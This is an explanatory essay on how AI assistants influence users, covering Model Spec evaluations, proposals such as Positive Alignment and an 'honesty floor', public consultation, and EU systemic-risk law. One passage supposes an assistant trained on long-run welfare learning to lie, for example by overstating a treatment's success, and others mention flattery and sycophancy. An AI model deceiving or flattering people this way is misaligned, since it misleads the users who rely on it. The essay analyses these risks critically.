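In 2026, OpenAI released the first full version of Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec across its full range of goals. User agency is only one part of the Model Spec, so a model's overall compliance score could rise while the model became worse at leaving decisions to users. Scores for separate rules are more useful for detecting this.

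These tests can show whether an assistant behaves as its developer intended, but they don't measure how it affects people. An assistant could pass a test of whether it encourages learning by ending each answer with a question that students ignore. To find out whether a rule works, a developer would have to give one group an assistant with the trained behaviour and another group an otherwise identical assistant without it, then test the people in both groups later, as in the experiments on social media feeds.

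### Who may decide what influence is good

An instruction to foster independent thinking reflects a view of how people ought to use an assistant that some people don't share. For example, an adult who wants a finished letter to the tax office may reasonably resent a lesson in tax law. Another worry, a political one, is that a company that can train its assistant to keep a population's opinions varied could use similar methods to steer those opinions.

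OpenAI addresses these concerns by stating that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". To avoid paternalism, it tries to let users easily override as many of its instructions as possible.

Defenders of societal aims can reply that a widely used assistant influences people whatever its makers choose. For example, any answer about taxes has to put one argument first and leave others out. OpenAI partly agrees, as it treats refusing to discuss a polarising subject as a form of agenda that implicitly endorses the status quo.

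Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not justify every kind. People can judge and change a default they know about, but not a hidden attempt to move them towards a particular view. Developers can also reduce some influence without deciding what people should think. For example, if the first argument in a reply carries extra weight, they can randomize the order so the same side doesn't always benefit.

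*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users decide what kind of influence they want from AI. The team includes researchers from universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness, and should also try to help people flourish. Because people disagree about what a good life is, they think each user should be able to choose what an assistant optimises for. One person might want it only to follow instructions, while another might ask it to support a long-term ambition.

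Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", in which experts decide what is good for people. If a student tells an assistant in September to give only hints, the assistant is following the student's own plan when it refuses to write an essay in November. Without the earlier request, the refusal would be the company's decision. The distinction is less clear if the student wants to cancel the arrangement the night before a deadline. Letting students cancel immediately may defeat the arrangement's purpose, but refusing would put their earlier choice above their current one.

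One person's consent also doesn't cover effects on other people. A person can choose an assistant that always supports one political party, but their neighbours have not agreed to live with the consequences for public debate. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that aiming at flourishing might prevent problems such as sycophancy. They base this partly on evidence that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms, so their claim about AI remains a hypothesis worth testing.

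In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (June 2026), Kazeev and Phan are more willing to overrule people's present preferences. They argue that people often reward flattery and convenient falsehoods even though they say they want an honest, accurate assistant. They therefore want developers to train a model to be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this "floor", the assistant could adapt to different cultures and to legitimate disagreements about values.

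Kazeev and Phan warn that an assistant trained only on how people's lives turn out would learn to lie when lying helps. Exaggerating a treatment's chances of success may persuade a patient to keep taking it, and overstating someone's talent may help them finish training for a marathon. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole, and it is why they treat honesty as a limit instead of one benefit to weigh against others. The same danger applies to any training on long-run welfare, including the hindsight method tested on shopping advice, because someone can be glad of a result that a lie helped bring about.

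The floor would rule out much flattery and misinformation, but it would do less to prevent the main cumulative effects. An assistant could give a million students accurate, honest and lawful answers to their homework and still leave them unable to do it alone. Kazeev and Phan would judge competence by the user's goal, but a student's goal may sometimes be just to finish. The floor also doesn't specify how varied a million honest recommendations should be.

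For disagreements above the floor, Kazeev and Phan discuss three forms of pluralism from earlier research. An assistant can present a range of reasonable views, give answers in proportion to their support in the population, or let each user steer it towards a chosen perspective. In the earlier example of a town's budget surplus, these correspond closely to presenting both sides, sampling 60 to 40 and repeating each person's view. Choosing between them is therefore partly a choice about how a population's opinions will develop.

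### Asking the public

If neither a company nor each user acting alone should settle these questions, a company could ask the public. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said the studies had led to some changes in the Model Spec, but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The September 2025 version also included several improvements based on public input.

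OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Consultation can reveal objections that the company's staff had not thought of. But a random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to show the range of opinion within that group. And however many people a company consults, its staff still choose the questions and decide which answers to adopt.

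The company could give the public more control by promising in advance to adopt whatever a randomly selected assembly decided on a narrow question, such as whether an assistant for schools should give hints before answers. The company could refuse only if it published a reason. This would be closer to the fair public deliberation that Gabriel and colleagues recommend. It would also raise the question of which country's public should decide, since one assistant serves people in many countries.

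Kazeev and Phan are wary of leaving everything to a procedure, because the participants may endorse dishonesty or corruption. But someone also has to decide what their minimum standards include and how strictly to enforce them. Combining a fixed minimum of honesty with public decisions about contested trade-offs would limit both dangers, though people would still disagree about which questions the minimum should settle and which the public should decide.

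### What institutions can do that a model cannot

Even an excellent rule covers only the assistants whose developers adopt it. A student who dislikes an assistant that gives hints can open another that gives answers. A school can respond more effectively by holding some exams without AI, which gives students a reason to learn the material no matter which assistant they use. A hospital can likewise maintain its doctors' skills by scheduling practice without AI, because it knows which skills they need in an emergency, while Claude and ChatGPT usually lack that information.

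OpenAI writes that changing a model's behaviour cannot reduce every risk. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single company or regulator. Their proposals include public constitutions, independent audits, ways to resolve disputes, and markets for middleware (software that sits between a user and a model). With middleware, a library or a newspaper could offer its own settings for an assistant that a company trained.

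Several centres of oversight make it harder for one organisation's mistakes to affect everyone, but they can also split responsibility. If a school district's settings make an assistant too compliant, the district may blame the model and the developer may blame the settings. Local control can also be harmful, for instance if a government uses it to hide criticism. An audit would need to cover the model with the local settings people use, as well as the model alone.

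### What European law requires

Two European Union laws require companies to examine "systemic risks". In the AI Act, this requirement applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations, though the European Commission can designate others. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to these models' advanced capabilities and has a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

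Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026.

The phrase "society as a whole" is broad, but it's unclear how far these duties cover slow effects. A loss of variety, for example, might come more from a model's popularity than from its advanced capabilities. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation concerns deliberate attempts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour, so it may not cover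 a slight, unintended slant. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include dependence if they judged it serious enough.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design and use of very large online platforms and search engines, including their algorithms. The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks include harm to public debate, elections, fundamental rights, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must also take reasonable measures to reduce these risks, pay for an independent annual audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

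These categories fit cumulative effects better than the code's four named risks do, but the law does not automatically cover chatbots. It applies to search engines and to platforms that spread users' content to the public. A chatbot that talks with users privately fits neither description well, although one that searches the web may count as a search engine.

Neither law sets a limit on homogenisation or requires a company to test whether people can still work without its assistant. Under both, the company first assesses which gradual changes are serious enough to count as systemic risks, and the Commission can then challenge that assessment.
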